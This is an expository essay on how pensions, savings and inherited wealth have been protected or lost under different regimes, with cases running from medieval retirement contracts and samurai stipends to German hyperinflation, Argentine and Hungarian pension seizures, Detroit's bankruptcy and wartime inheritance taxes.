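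Carl Henrik Knutsen and Magnus Rasmussen develop this idea in *The Autocratic Welfare State* (2017), using data on 140 countries that go back to the 1880s. They found that autocracies were no less likely than democracies to have old-age pensions, though their pensions covered fewer people. A dictator who needs the army's support can pay officers well this year, but the officers may doubt that the money will keep coming. A pension written into law makes future payments more believable and gives the officers a reason to want the regime to last. Consistent with this, autocracies with pension programmes were less likely to collapse. But stable regimes may also find it easier to set up pensions, which could explain some of the relationship.

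Grünewald's *From Benefits and Beneficiaries* (2021) compared countries' first pension laws. Democracies covered a larger share of the population, and long-established democracies covered more than new ones. Autocracies covered fewer people but replaced more of their previous earnings. A government that depends on a few supporters can afford to be generous to each of them, whereas one that needs millions of votes has to divide the money among more people.

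Total pension spending does not show who received the pensions. Under a dictatorship, a retired officer or railwayman could do well, while an elderly farm labourer, whom the regime did not need, often had no pension. Voting does not explain why governments have pensions at all, but it helps explain why pensions reached people like the farm labourer.

### Pensions that create their own defenders

In many countries, old people became a strong political group only after pensions existed, which is the reverse of the order in most explanations based on voting. Germany passed the first national old-age pension law in 1889, before it had a large group of pensioners to demand one. The chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, hoped to win workers away from socialism.

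The effect of existing benefits is central to the political scientist Paul Pierson's *The New Politics of the Welfare State* (1996). The conservative governments that came to power in Britain in 1979 and in the United States in 1981 wanted to shrink the welfare state, but they cut much less than they had hoped. Pierson argued that this was because the politics of cutting benefits differs from the politics of introducing them. A politician who introduces a pension can claim credit for it, while one who cuts a pension imposes a definite loss on a particular group in return for a small and uncertain gain to everyone else. Fiona Ross, discussing this argument, writes that voters punish losses more readily than they reward gains, so leaders who need to save money put much of their effort into avoiding blame.

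Benefits also give people a reason to organise. Once millions of people receive a pension, they share an interest in keeping it, and an association that offers to defend it can recruit them easily. Retirement also gives them time to write letters and attend meetings.

Andrea Campbell tested this account in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), a study of older Americans. In the early 1950s, when Social Security was small and many old people received nothing from it, they were not especially active in politics. As benefits grew over the following decades, they became more active relative to the young, and by the end of the century they were among the most active age groups. They also wrote to Congress in large numbers when politicians threatened their benefits, as the Reagan administration did in 1981.

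Older Americans also became healthier, richer and better educated over those decades, and any of these changes could have made them more politically active. Campbell's evidence on income is harder to explain this way. Rich people usually take part in politics more than poor people do, but on Social Security, Campbell found that older people with low incomes, who depended most on the pension, were more likely to take action than those with high incomes.

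If Pierson and Campbell are right, pensioners' political strength comes partly from the pension itself. That strength can help explain why a pension survives, but not why it began. This also means that a group that has never received anything cannot count on the same protection, even if it is just as large and needy. And if a government let a pension shrink slowly enough, pensioners might lose some of the money, time and common purpose they now use to defend it.

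Groups can also protect their payments without elections. Officers who expect a pension can threaten a dictator more seriously than pensioners can threaten a prime minister. This may be why Mulligan and colleagues found so little difference in spending between democracies and autocracies. Both kinds of government have to worry about cutting payments to a group that is used to receiving them and can cause trouble.

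People other than organised pensioners also defend the pension. According to *Yes, Voters Will Sit on Their Hands*, an essay on American attitudes to these benefits, 3.7% of people aged 60 and over want to cut Social Security, compared with 7.5% of people under 30. The difference is in the direction self-interest would predict, but it is small. More than nine in ten young people do not want cuts, even though a review of polling by the NIRS (2025) found that younger Americans are less confident that they will ever receive the pension.

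These figures, which the essay treats as evidence that voters are not selfish, are weaker evidence than they look. Boskin and colleagues' estimates imply that most voters, including many who will lose money over their lifetimes, would still gain financially from keeping current benefits, so selfish and unselfish voters would mostly give pollsters the same answer. People in their early twenties are the best test because they have paid in very little, and they too overwhelmingly oppose cuts. Some may be thinking of their parents or believe that old people deserve support.

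The same research suggests how this near-unanimity could break down. Boskin and colleagues found that if people vote in their financial interest, no reform can win a majority against the existing system, but some can win against other reforms. A pension may therefore be very safe while voters can keep the existing system, but much less safe once the money to pay for it runs short and they have to choose a reform.

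### Which cuts survive

The British winter fuel payment illustrates Pierson's argument. The government used to give almost every pensioner household £200 or £300 a year. In July 2024 a newly elected Labour government announced that it would restrict the payment to pensioners on means-tested benefits. About 10 million people stood to lose it. The expected saving was around £1.4 billion a year, or less than £40 for each income-tax payer, which few of them would have noticed.

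The cut remained unpopular, although the government might have expected voters to forget it before the next general election, which was up to five years away. Many Labour politicians blamed it for the party's poor results in the local elections of May 2025. The following month the government restored the payment to pensioners in England and Wales with incomes of up to £35,000, more than three quarters of all pensioners there. Better-off pensioners still lost it. Their votes counted as much as anyone else's, but it was harder to argue that they needed help with their heating.

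Inflation had already reduced the payment by more than this, without any comparable argument and without a minister having to announce it. The basic amount had been £200 since the winter of 2000, apart from temporary additions, and by 2024 it bought over 40% less. Every recipient had lost about £80 a year in real terms.

France's pension reform of 2023 set out to raise the minimum retirement age from 62 to 64, by three months for each successive year of birth. It did not change payments to people who had already retired. Workers led the opposition, as Browning's model would predict, since people in their fifties had paid in for decades and were about to collect. More than a million people marched against the reform, and unions organised months of strikes. President Emmanuel Macron's government lacked a secure majority, so it used a constitutional power to pass the law without a final vote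 in the National Assembly.

The reform went ahead despite the protests and was suspended only after parliament changed. An early election in 2024 left Macron's allies weaker still, and in October 2025 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu offered to suspend the reform to keep the Socialists from helping to bring down the government. Parliament approved the suspension that December, halting the increase in the retirement age at 62 years and nine months until January 2028, after the next presidential election. Votes clearly made a difference here, though they were votes in a divided parliament and the main beneficiaries were people still at work.

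The United States made a similar change in 1983, and it has lasted. Social Security was close to running out of money, so both parties agreed to a package of tax increases and benefit cuts. Congress raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67. People can still claim a reduced pension at 62, but they now get 70% of the full amount instead of 80%, a cut of one eighth.

The package also made some benefits taxable for the first time. The tax applied only above certain incomes, so fewer than one pensioner in ten paid it at first. Congress did not adjust those income limits for inflation, and roughly half of all recipients eventually had to pay.

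The American increase in the retirement age took effect much more slowly than the French one. France began to apply its reform five months after enacting it, to people who were already 61 or 62. The American law did not affect anyone's retirement until 2000, and it exempted everyone who was over 45 when it passed. Only people who were 23 or younger in 1983 had to wait the full two years longer, and many of them were not yet old enough to vote.

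## Contracts, courts and funds, and how savings and pensions were lost anyway

The Americans who lost up to two years of full pension in 1983 had no contract to sue on, because their pensions were set by a law, which Congress changed. Centuries earlier, many European peasants retired under contracts that gave their land to successors in return for food, fuel and lodging. If the successors stopped providing these, the retired peasants could ask a court to enforce the contract or order the land's return.

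### Land in exchange for food and lodging

In 1348 Godfrey Welshe of Alciston in Sussex surrendered two standard peasant holdings to his son, who promised him 12 bushels of grain a year for life, 4 of wheat and 8 of barley. Christopher Dyer's *Peasants as consumers* (2012) gives this as a typical example, although most English contracts promised only "food and drink" or a share of the family's meals. Some contracts promised so much grain that the retired peasant probably sold part of it, and those who agreed to provide it were probably desperate for land.

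People who had more property to hand over could usually negotiate better terms. In a poor household, an old parent might get a bed in the corner. Better-off townspeople asked for private rooms, somewhere to cook, regular new clothes, provision for a servant and the freedom to entertain guests, according to ORB's *Retirement*, an entry in an online reference work on the Middle Ages.

In the English countryside, manor courts recorded these contracts. Villagers held their land from a lord and had to report any transfer to the lord's court, which could record the conditions at the same time. *Some Aspects of Social Security in Medieval England* (Clark, 1982) uses these records to show that peasants transferred property on the condition that the recipient support them. Some contracts added to the support a family would have given anyway, but others replaced it, so even peasants with no spouse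 or children could often arrange a secure old age. This is evidence that the affection of working children was not the only thing protecting the old.

Manor courts also heard villagers' private lawsuits. Campop (2025), a Cambridge research group on population history, describes how this encouraged lending and made it safer for peasants to invest in animals and buildings. Under coverture, married women could not make contracts or sue in their own right, but widows could. History News Network's *Medieval Pension Crisis* describes a peasant widow at High Easter in Essex who fought her daughter in court over her own retirement arrangement in the years after the Black Death.

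A bond could serve as security instead of land. In the 1330s an English townswoman, Alice, the widow of William de Glosbrigge, seems to have exchanged a rent she had inherited for food, clothing and lodging. The rent was worth 104 shillings a year, so the man who supported her made a profit if he could do it for less. He also signed a document acknowledging that he owed her the rent. According to ORB, this served as a bond, so she could demand the money if he stopped feeding her.

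Nordic law built a similar incentive into inheritance. Moring's *Property and Power* quotes a medieval Swedish law under which an old or sick landholder offered the land to the children in court, starting with the eldest. Whoever took care of the parent received full compensation before the other heirs divided the rest. A child who threw a parent out owed a fine of three marks for every year this lasted.

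*The institution of retirement on Scanian estates in the nineteenth century* (Lundh and Olsson, 2002) explains how later Swedish contracts protected retired farmers. In the Middle Ages they usually kept ownership of the land until they died. After a law of 1734, the land passed to the successor as soon as both sides signed, but the law treated the transfer as a conditional gift. A farmer whose successor broke the contract could take the farm back and find somebody else. The parties also registered the contract as a mortgage, so if the successor sold the farm, the buyer had to go on supporting the old couple and therefore paid a lower price.

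Lundh and Olsson compared these freeholders with tenants on large estates in Scania, in the far south of Sweden. Tenants followed the same custom and retired at about the same age, but they did not own the land they handed over. Freehold farmers received an average of 5.6 barrels of grain a year per retired person, while tenant farmers averaged between 1.6 and 3.1, depending on the estate. Better farms probably do not explain the whole difference, because even smallholders and cottagers in freehold parishes received 3.4 barrels.

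A tenant's contract needed the estate owner's approval, and the owner could change it. On the Trolleholm estate, the owner cut some pensions from four barrels to three and approved others only while reserving the right to change them later. In 1801 a tenant on another estate received no pension because he had "more ruined than improved" his farm. Estate owners still had reasons to let most old tenants have something. Without pensions, the owners would have had to support many of them through poor relief. Tenants who expected a pension were also more willing to make way for younger and stronger farmers.

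Even a freeholder's contract depended on what the farm could produce. A man from the Swedish parish of Glimåkra recalled that the retired couple on one farm were entitled to 12,000 litres of rye a year, as well as meat, malt, nuts, grazing for two cows and rides to church. He said they lived so long that supporting them ruined several owners in succession. People with no land had nothing to exchange for support, and often worked for as long as they could before turning to begging or poor relief.

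*The property and kin relationships of retired farmers* (Gaunt, 2011), a study of northern and central Europe, begins with modern social workers who wanted adult children to take their old parents back into their homes. The contracts suggest that peasants who lived with their children did not always rely on goodwill. In the Dutch town of Harderwijk, a woman who gave her property to her daughter in return for her keep had a yearly payment of 8 guilders written into the contract in case they could not get along.

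### What a government must do to cancel a claim

A peasant's son could break a retirement contract, but he could not change the law on contracts. A government that owes someone a pension may be able to do both, though how hard this is depends partly on the legal form of the pension claim.

| Form | What the holder has | How a government can cancel it openly | How a government can erode it |
|---|---|---|---|
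| Private funded pension | Assets in an account or trust | Take the assets, or press the holder to give them up | Tax the returns, or make funds buy its debt |
| Public employee's contractual pension | A contract with a public employer | Break the contract and defend this in court, or use bankruptcy | Stop raising payments in line with prices |
| Government bond | A promise of fixed payments | Default, or impose new terms | Allow inflation |
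| Statutory benefit | Whatever the current law provides | Pass another law | Raise the pension age, or change how benefits rise with prices |

The American case *Lynch v. United States* (1934) shows the value of a contract. During the First World War the federal government sold insurance policies to soldiers, and in 1933 Congress repealed the laws behind some of them to save money. The Supreme Court held that the policies were contracts and that Congress could not cancel them just to reduce spending. It added that veterans' pensions were gratuities, which Congress could withdraw. A wounded soldier might therefore have had a secure claim to his insurance payments but not to the pension the same government paid him for the same wound.

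The plaintiff in *Perry v. United States* (1935) held a $10,000 government bond that promised payment in gold. Congress had cancelled such promises and devalued the dollar, so he asked for about $16,900 in paper money. The court held that Congress had no power to break the promise in its own bonds, but it awarded him nothing beyond the $10,000 because he had not shown that this sum would buy less in the United States than before.

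Contracts have sometimes given public employees better protection. The Illinois constitution makes a public pension an enforceable contract and forbids the state to reduce its benefits. In 2013 the legislature cut future pension increases for teachers and other employees because the pension funds were more than $100 billion short. The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law in 2015, even though the state argued it was in a financial emergency.

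### Nestor's pension

Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant to the United States, paid Social Security taxes from 1936 until he retired in 1955, and then received $55.60 a month, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In 1956 the government deported him for having been a member of the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939. A 1954 law took benefits away from people deported on such grounds, so the government stopped his payments. Nestor sued and won in a lower court, which held that the law had deprived him of an accrued property right.

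The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Flemming v. Nestor*. The majority's opinion, which the Social Security Administration publishes as *SSCD 60-1. Termination of Benefits Because of Deportation; Constitutionality of Section 202(n)* (1960), distinguished Social Security from an annuity. An annuity is a contract under which the buyer's premiums determine the payments, whereas a worker's Social Security benefit depends on past earnings and not directly on taxes paid. The original Social Security Act had also reserved to Congress the right to "alter, amend, or repeal" any part of it. The majority thought the program needed this flexibility because it had to operate indefinitely, under economic conditions its designers could not predict.

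The constitutional guarantee of due process still protected Nestor against an arbitrary cut, but the U.S. Supreme Court would intervene only if a law was "utterly lacking in rational justification". The majority easily found a justification: one purpose of Social Security might be to support spending in American shops, and a deported pensioner would spend the money abroad. It did not matter whether anyone in Congress had thought of this.

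The vote was 5–4, according to Oregon State University's *The Taxing and Spending Clause*. In the dissents summarised by Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, one justice argued that the government had taken Nestor's property without compensation and had punished him for joining a party when that was legal. Another, William O. Douglas, said that Nestor had earned his benefits through years of work and contributions, and that only a convicted criminal should lose them.

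By the majority's reasoning, tens of millions of other Americans have no property right in their Social Security benefits either. They have kept receiving them, which suggests that politics protects them more than the courts do. Nestor lacked that political protection too, because he was not a citizen and could not vote, and in 1954 few politicians would have risked their seats to defend the pensions of deported Communists. An unpopular person may easily lose a statutory benefit that is quite safe for a large group of voters.

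### The samurai stipends

Japan's samurai had lived for generations on hereditary stipends, which their lords usually paid in rice. The stipends had originally supported soldiers, but after more than two centuries of peace, many samurai were officials or had little to do. Sakeda and Akita estimate in *The Samurai Disestablished* that the class made up five or six percent of a population of about 30 million. Samurai claims to the stipends rested on long custom and the goodwill of lords, and no independent court could enforce them.

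In 1868 a coalition led by samurai from south-western Japan overthrew the shogun, the country's military ruler, and formed the Meiji government. It soon began to cut the stipends of its defeated opponents. Nakamura, in *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)*, estimates that by January 1870 the shogun's own retainers had lost 82% of their stipends, which was close to abolition without compensation. Some of them followed the former shogun to the domain of Shizuoka, where men who had once held land yielding 3,000 koku of rice or more (a koku is about 180 litres) received 18 koku. By the end of 1871 the average stipend in Shizuoka was 10.9 koku, barely enough to keep a family. Across Japan, stipends had fallen by 38% by the summer of 1871.

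The lords did much better. In 1869 they formally returned their domains to the emperor, and the government gave each a tenth of his domain's revenue as a private income. Many had spent less than that on their own households, so their personal incomes rose. Nakamura notes that former lords generally became capitalists or lived on returns from property, while many of their retainers fell into poverty or went to work for wages.

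The government abolished the domains in 1871 and had to pay the remaining stipends itself. According to Samurai Archives, an online encyclopedia, the stipends took up as much as half of state revenue around 1873. That December the government began to tax stipends and offered to buy out the smaller ones. The National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend (100Yen)* describes an offer to volunteers with less than 100 koku a year, paid half in cash and half in government certificates. Sakeda and Akita put the total at six years' stipend, with 8% interest on the certificates. Over the next three years, 94,656 samurai accepted.

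In 1876 the government made the exchange compulsory. Samurai with stipends worth ¥1,000 a year or more received bonds worth 5 to 7.5 years' income, at 5% interest, so a stipend of exactly ¥1,000 became ¥250 to ¥375 a year in interest. For smaller stipends the bonds could be worth as much as 14 years' income and pay up to 7%, so the poorest samurai could keep up to 98% of their income at the time. But many of them had already had their stipends cut. Abei Iwane, a samurai from a defeated domain, had a hereditary stipend of 16 koku, down from his father's 65.

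The bonds then lost value because the government printed money to pay for a war against samurai rebels in 1877. By 1880 the price of rice had roughly doubled, so the interest on a bond, which was fixed in yen, bought about half as much. The samurai thus lost part of their income to open cuts, received partial compensation for the rest, and lost some of that compensation to inflation.

Above all, the samurai had no leverage left over the government, which had introduced conscription in 1873 and no longer depended on them to fight. Several groups of samurai rebelled, partly over the loss of their stipends, and the new conscript army defeated the largest of these revolts. Many government leaders were samurai themselves, but this did not protect the stipends. Some recipients agreed with the policy. Abei complained that officials were making it too hard for him to give up his stipend, and argued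 that anyone with an unearned income deprived somebody else of what they had worked for. In his district, though, only 10–20% of samurai were willing to give up their stipends.

### German savings in the inflation of 1923

In 1914 a retired German might have lived on government bonds, a mortgage loan to a neighbour and an account at a savings bank. Germany had well-established courts that could enforce all of these claims, but each claim was to a fixed number of marks, and the government could create more.

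The German government borrowed heavily to pay for the First World War and afterwards relied increasingly on printing money. A dollar cost 4.2 marks in 1914 and 4.2 trillion marks in November 1923. By then the government's war debt of about 154 billion marks was worth roughly 15 pfennigs in pre-war money, even though the government had not repudiated any bonds. Private debtors benefited too, and a farmer could pay off a mortgage with less than the price of an egg.

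On 28 November 1923, days after the inflation ended, Germany's highest civil court held that a borrower who repaid a mortgage in worthless paper money was violating the civil code's duty of good faith. The government considered a law to forbid any revaluation of old debts, but judges publicly warned that they might refuse to apply it. Instead, a decree of February 1924 restored mortgages to 15% of their original gold value, and a law of July 1925 raised this to 25%.

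The 1925 law treated other claims less generously. For every 10,000 marks of pre-war savings:

- a mortgage lender could claim 2,500 marks, although the borrower could usually wait until 1932 to repay;
- a customer of a savings bank could expect at least 1,250;
- someone who had owned government bonds since before July 1920 could also get 1,250, plus interest, but only when their bond came up in a lottery spread over thirty years;
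- someone who had bought the same government bonds later received new ones for 250, which paid no interest while Germany still owed reparations.

So the government asked private borrowers to repay a larger share of their debts than it repaid of its own. Many elderly savers had to apply for means-tested relief. In the 1920s they campaigned for a legal right to a pension instead, but did not succeed.

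Workers covered by the state's old-age insurance had a weaker claim in law, since parliament could change it at any time. The insurance scheme also lost most of its reserves in the inflation, and pensions fell far behind prices. But it kept paying by collecting new contributions from people who were working, so in effect it became a pay-as-you-go pension. A retired shopkeeper who had saved in government bonds had no similar source of new money.

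The savers still held their titles, but nothing had protected the value of the payments they were owed. A Swedish farmer whose contract specified barrels of grain did not have this problem. Today some governments sell bonds whose payments rise with prices, which protects savers in a similar way unless the government defaults or tampers with the price index.

### Private pension accounts in Argentina and Hungary

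Argentina introduced private pension accounts in 1994, and many economists expected them to be safer from politicians than a state pension. By 2008 about 9.5 million people had accounts, which held around $30 billion in total, more than half of it in Argentine government debt. Savers had already lost money when the government defaulted in 2001 on bonds it had pressed the funds to buy.

In October 2008 President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner proposed to abolish the private accounts and transfer their assets to the state pension agency. Congress passed the law about a month later. The government said it was protecting savers from the global financial crisis. It also had large debts to repay in 2009 and few willing lenders.

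The law credited account holders with the years they had spent in the private system and promised them a state pension at least as good as the one they would have had. But they now had a statutory benefit in place of assets they owned, and a later government could change it. Argentina introduced a less generous formula for raising pensions in 2017 and suspended automatic increases at the end of 2019, when prices were rising by more than 50% a year.

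Hungary used a less direct method in 2010–11. About three million workers had to pay part of their pension contributions into private funds, which held assets worth roughly 10% of national income. To reduce its deficit, Viktor Orbán's new government first diverted these contributions into its own budget. It then announced that members would move to the state system unless they applied by the end of January 2011 to stay in their private fund. Those who stayed would earn no further rights to a state pension, even though their employers would still pay for one.

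About 97% of members moved to the state scheme, which gave them credit for their years of membership. They could take in cash any return their account had earned above inflation. The government used much of the money to cover its spending and pay off debt. It later dropped the penalty for the roughly 100,000 who had stayed, so many people had given up their accounts to avoid a loss that the government never imposed.

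The Hungarian government did not have to seize any account against its owner's stated wishes, which made the policy harder to describe as expropriation. The Constitutional Court might have protected the account holders' property, but in November 2010, after the court struck down a retroactive tax on severance payments, parliament sharply restricted the court's power to review laws on the budget, taxes and contributions.

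It also helped both governments politically that they took assets workers could not spend for years and used them to support budgets that paid existing pensioners. Those pensioners had no immediate reason to object, and a 35-year-old worker would not feel the loss for about thirty years. The savings were held in a few institutions and recorded electronically, so the state did not have to collect them from millions of homes. In the seventeenth century, the City of London had found it similarly easy to spend the inheritances it was holding for orphans.

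### Detroit's pensioners

Detroit's retired employees appeared to have a stronger claim than Nestor did. Michigan's constitution makes accrued public pensions contractual obligations that the state and its cities may not diminish or impair. Detroit filed for bankruptcy in July 2013 with debts of about $18 billion. That December, federal judge Steven Rhodes ruled that the city could cut pensions anyway. He reasoned that bankruptcy exists to change contracts and that Michigan had protected pensions only as contracts, so federal bankruptcy law overrode the state's protection.

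Under the plan that Rhodes approved in November 2014, most retired city employees lost 4.5% of their monthly pension and all future cost-of-living increases. Some also had to return savings-account interest that the city considered excessive. Retired police officers and firefighters kept their basic pension but lost more than half of their annual increases. The city also cut its obligations for retirees' health care, which did not have the same constitutional protection as pensions, by about 90%.

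The 4.5% cut received most of the attention, but the lost increases could matter more. The general pension had previously gone up each year by 2.25% of its original amount. Take someone who was receiving $1,500 a month and would live another twenty years:

With the old increases: $1,500 × 1.45 = $2,175

After the bankruptcy: $1,500 × 0.955 = $1,432.50

By the end of the twenty years, this person would be getting 34% less than the city had promised, and only a small part of that reduction would come from an explicit cut.

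The losses could have been much worse. The city owned the building and collection of the Detroit Institute of Arts, and some creditors wanted the city to sell the paintings. Charitable foundations, the museum's donors and the state of Michigan agreed to provide more than $800 million over twenty years if the city used the money for pensions and transferred the art to an independent charity. General retirees would have faced a basic cut of about 27% if they had rejected the plan, and 73% of those who voted accepted it. People who cared about a museum partly saved their pensions, much as Jane spares the dog in Cohen's example because Bob cares about it. Some of the city's financial creditors had no such help and recovered less than 15 cents on the dollar.

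Detroit's pensioners also lacked insurance, because the federal agency that insures company pensions does not cover public ones. Many of the city's police officers and firefighters were not in Social Security either. A constitutional guarantee prevented the city from cutting pensions while it could pay, but provided no money when the city ran out.

### Who got paid

These failures show that the legal strength of a claim is a poor guide to what its holder will receive in a crisis. German bondholders had contracts and lost at least seven eighths of their pre-war savings, while the state's old-age insurance, which rested on an ordinary law, kept paying. The failures cannot show how often pensions or savings fail, because they are famous for having failed. Millions of people have collected on bonds and private pensions without trouble.

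Japan is an unusually good comparison because several groups had lent money to the same domains before the Meiji government abolished the domains. Nakamura puts the domains' domestic debts at 74 million yen. The government repudiated more than half of this and gave most of the remaining creditors bonds on poor terms. The bonds for older debts paid no interest for 50 years, and in 1875 they sold for 16% of their face value. Nakamura estimates that creditors lost about 80% overall. Many of the big moneylenders of Osaka went bankrupt.

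Farmers had lent the domains more than 3.68 million yen by paying taxes in advance. The government quietly allowed the domains to repay them, because it feared they would otherwise take up arms. Foreign lenders claimed 4 million yen, and after negotiations the government paid them 3.45 million in cash. The creditors who could start a revolt or call on a foreign power recovered most of their money, while the merchants, who could do neither, did not. Part of the difference may be that the debts to farmers and foreigners were smaller and therefore cheaper to repay.

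Almost all of the large losses also occurred when the government was short of money. Courts can stop a solvent government from saving money at the expense of people with contracts, as they did in *Lynch* and in Illinois. They are less useful when paying one group in full means another gets nothing, when the government can print the money it owes, or when it can change the court's powers.

Unlike any of the modern groups, the Swedish freeholders could recover a productive farm if the payments stopped, and the person who owed them food had no authority over the court that would return it. Their contracts also specified grain, so a fall in the value of money did not reduce what they received. The estate tenants followed the same customs and also received grain, but they depended on a landlord who owned the farm and could rewrite the agreement, and they usually got about half as much or less.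 Most modern pensioners are closer to the tenants, because the government that owes or regulates their pension also makes the law. Their security depends heavily on how much that government would lose by letting them down.

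## Why large inheritances survived the arrival of mass voting

Rich heirs look like an easy target in a democracy. They are few, other people do the work on their land and in their companies, and a government that took their money could give something to almost everyone else. Suppose a country has five voters, who own 10, 20, 30, 40 and 400. A 10% levy on wealth raises 50, which the government shares out equally:

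| Owns | Pays | Receives | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | +9 |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | +8 |
| 30 | 3 | 10 | +7 |
| 40 | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| 400 | 40 | 10 | −30 |

The median voter, who owns 30, pays 3 and gets back 10. The levy passes by four votes to one.

The same four people would vote for a tax far above 10%, even one that took everything and divided it equally, leaving each person with 100. Economists usually assume that voters would stop well short of this because heavy taxes discourage people from working and saving. That is a weaker defence of inheritances than of earnings, because the person who built the fortune is dead and a tax can no longer affect how much they work or save. Hume argued that property should pass to children because this encourages their parents. His argument is a reason to protect an old fortune only if taking it would frighten people who are still building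 new ones.

Many people expected the poor to use their votes to tax the rich. In 1833, when only well-off Frenchmen could vote, the labour organiser Albert Laponneraye urged workers to be republicans because only the rich would pay taxes under a republic. *Wealth Inequality and Democracy* (Scheve and Stasavage 2017) compares such hopes with what happened. The richest 1% of the French owned 46% of the country's wealth in 1810. From the 1870s France was a stable democracy in which all men could vote, but the top 1%'s share did not fall for two decades, and then it rose to 60% in 1910.

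Scheve and Stasavage also studied eleven rich countries between 1900 and 2010 and found no sign that competitive elections reduced the share of the top 1%. Their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a reduction of about one and a half percentage points every five years, which would add up over a generation. But the French heirs had more after forty years of mass voting than before it, so votes alone were clearly not enough to dispossess them.

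### Votes, wars and tax rates

Many governments taxed inheritances long before most people could vote, but at rates too low to make much difference to a large fortune. To find out why rates later rose, Scheve and Stasavage, in *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), collected the top rates of inheritance tax in nineteen countries from 1816 to 2000. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in countries that took a step, such as widening the suffrage, with the change over the same years in countries that did not. If the top rate rises by 3 points in both groups, the wider suffrage has made no difference.

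Researchers found that extending the vote had little effect on top inheritance tax rates, whereas mobilising a mass army for war had a large effect.

Britain's top rate of estate duty rose from 8% in 1894 to 15% in 1910, 40% in 1919 and 80% by 1949. Britain gave all men the vote in 1918, during the First World War, so we cannot separate the effects of the war and the wider suffrage using British rates alone. France and the United States provide better evidence because both had given most male citizens the vote decades before 1914, yet neither taxed large inheritances heavily until around the First World War.

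Scheve and Stasavage use voters' ideas about fairness to explain the effect of war. Some voters believe everyone should pay the same tax rate, just as everyone has one vote, while others believe the rich should pay a higher rate because they can afford it. The argument from ability to pay has seldom won on its own, and in the eleven countries with long records of wealth, top inheritance tax rates did not tend to rise when the rich got richer.

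War gave supporters of heavy taxes on the rich a different argument. The state was conscripting young men to fight, while many owners of capital were too old to serve. Supporters argued that heavy taxes on these owners could make up for the unequal sacrifice, and called such taxes the conscription of wealth. Scheve and Stasavage call this kind of argument compensatory, because the tax is meant to offset a privilege the state has given the rich.

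Income tax changed in the same way. In rich countries that mobilised for the First World War, the average top rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920, according to New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's book on the subject. In countries that did not mobilise, it rose from 10% to 17%. The increase was therefore 52 points larger in the countries that mobilised. The difference was smaller for the Second World War, partly because top rates were already high and partly because countries that stayed out raised theirs too.

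Fairness may be only part of the explanation, because governments at war also need a lot of money and the rich have it. Fairness and the need for money are hard to separate as explanations, since the countries that conscripted the most men also tended to run up the largest debts.

Taxes on the rich also depended on how strong the rich were. In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) studied up to 18 countries from the late nineteenth century to the 2010s, as well as votes on tax bills in the United States Senate between 1913 and 2008. They argue that war sets off a class conflict in which the poor want the rich to pay in exchange for conscription, while the rich want lower taxes because they expect to lose wealth in the war anyway. They found that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the resources to prevent it, as measured by their share of national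 income. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the five-voter example, in which the other four voters gain more from a levy when the fifth is richer.

Poor and middling voters had been a majority in France for decades before 1914. Once the war began, the government could not fight without them, and it had to ask them to risk their lives, a much greater sacrifice than paying taxes. Large inheritances were therefore in most danger when the government most needed people without wealth. At other times, the majority mostly left heirs alone, even though it could have outvoted them at any election.

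### What the heirs kept

In Britain, most rich families kept legal title to whatever they had not sold, given away or paid in tax, but the rich as a group lost most of their share of the country's wealth. Alvaredo, Atkinson and Morelli (2018), in *Top wealth shares in the UK over more than a century*, estimated this share from tax records of estates. The richest 1% owned about 70% of personal wealth before 1914 and about 16% in 1980. Their share has risen somewhat since the mid-1980s.

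The top 1% of estates' share of the total fell by 48.7 percentage points between 1914 and 1979, mostly in peacetime. The years of the two world wars account for only 10.5 points. This is compatible with Scheve and Stasavage's account, because an increase in inheritance tax in 1919 applies to a fortune only when its owner dies, which may be thirty years later.

In France, too, the top 1%'s share of wealth fell steeply from its peak of 60%, reaching its low point towards the end of the twentieth century. In both countries, heirs' fortunes were mainly eroded rather than expropriated.

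Tax could severely erode a fortune. If £1 million were taxed at 80% at each of two deaths, only £40,000 would remain, although families could avoid much of this tax by giving property away early enough. A family's share of the country's wealth can also fall without anyone taking its property or violating its legal rights. If the family spends all the income from its fortune while the country's total wealth grows by 2% a year, its share falls by almost three quarters in 65 years.

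The share of wealth that the richest 1% lost did not go to most of the population. The economist Neil Cummins assembled records of every death and every grant of probate (a court's authority to deal with a dead person's estate) in England from 1892 to 1992. About 10% of people left enough to need probate in the 1890s. This rose to 40% by 1950 and stayed there. The median person died with almost nothing throughout the century, and after 1950 wealth shifted only among the richest 30%.

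These figures depend on what families declared. In another study, Cummins points out that the incentive to hide wealth grew enormously as tax rates rose, and identifies 8,549 dynasties that hid £7.7 billion. The journal version puts the hidden share of elite families' inheritances at 35% or more, according to the Morning Star's *England's elite hiding billions of inherited wealth*. If everyone in the top 1% had hidden 35% of what they owned, a declared share of 20% would mean a true share of about 28%. That is a substantial correction, but the share would still have fallen very far from 70%.

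Wealth shares describe a group whose members change. The top 1% of 1980 could have been the grandchildren of the top 1% of 1910 or different people. *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858-2012* (Clark and Cummins, 2014) follows families through 634 rare surnames, each held by at most 40 people in 1881. People who shared such a rare surname, such as Bazalgette or Angerstein, were probably related, so Clark and Cummins could treat each surname as one large family. They recorded the wealth at death of about 20,000 people with these names over five generations and compared it with the wealth left by people called Brown, a surname of average status.

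Clark and Cummins used an elasticity to measure how strongly wealth persists from one generation to the next. An elasticity of 1 would mean that a family 50 times richer than average stays 50 times richer, and an elasticity of 0 would mean that its children are no richer than average. They estimated it at 0.43 to 0.50 when they matched individual fathers with their children, and at about 0.75 when they compared whole surname groups.

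The difference is large over several generations. The surnames that Clark and Cummins classed as rich typically left more than about 55 times as much as the Browns in 1858–87. Starting from 55 times the norm:

| Elasticity | Children | Great-great-grandchildren |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 6 times the norm | 1.2 times |
| 0.75 | 20 times the norm | 3.5 times |

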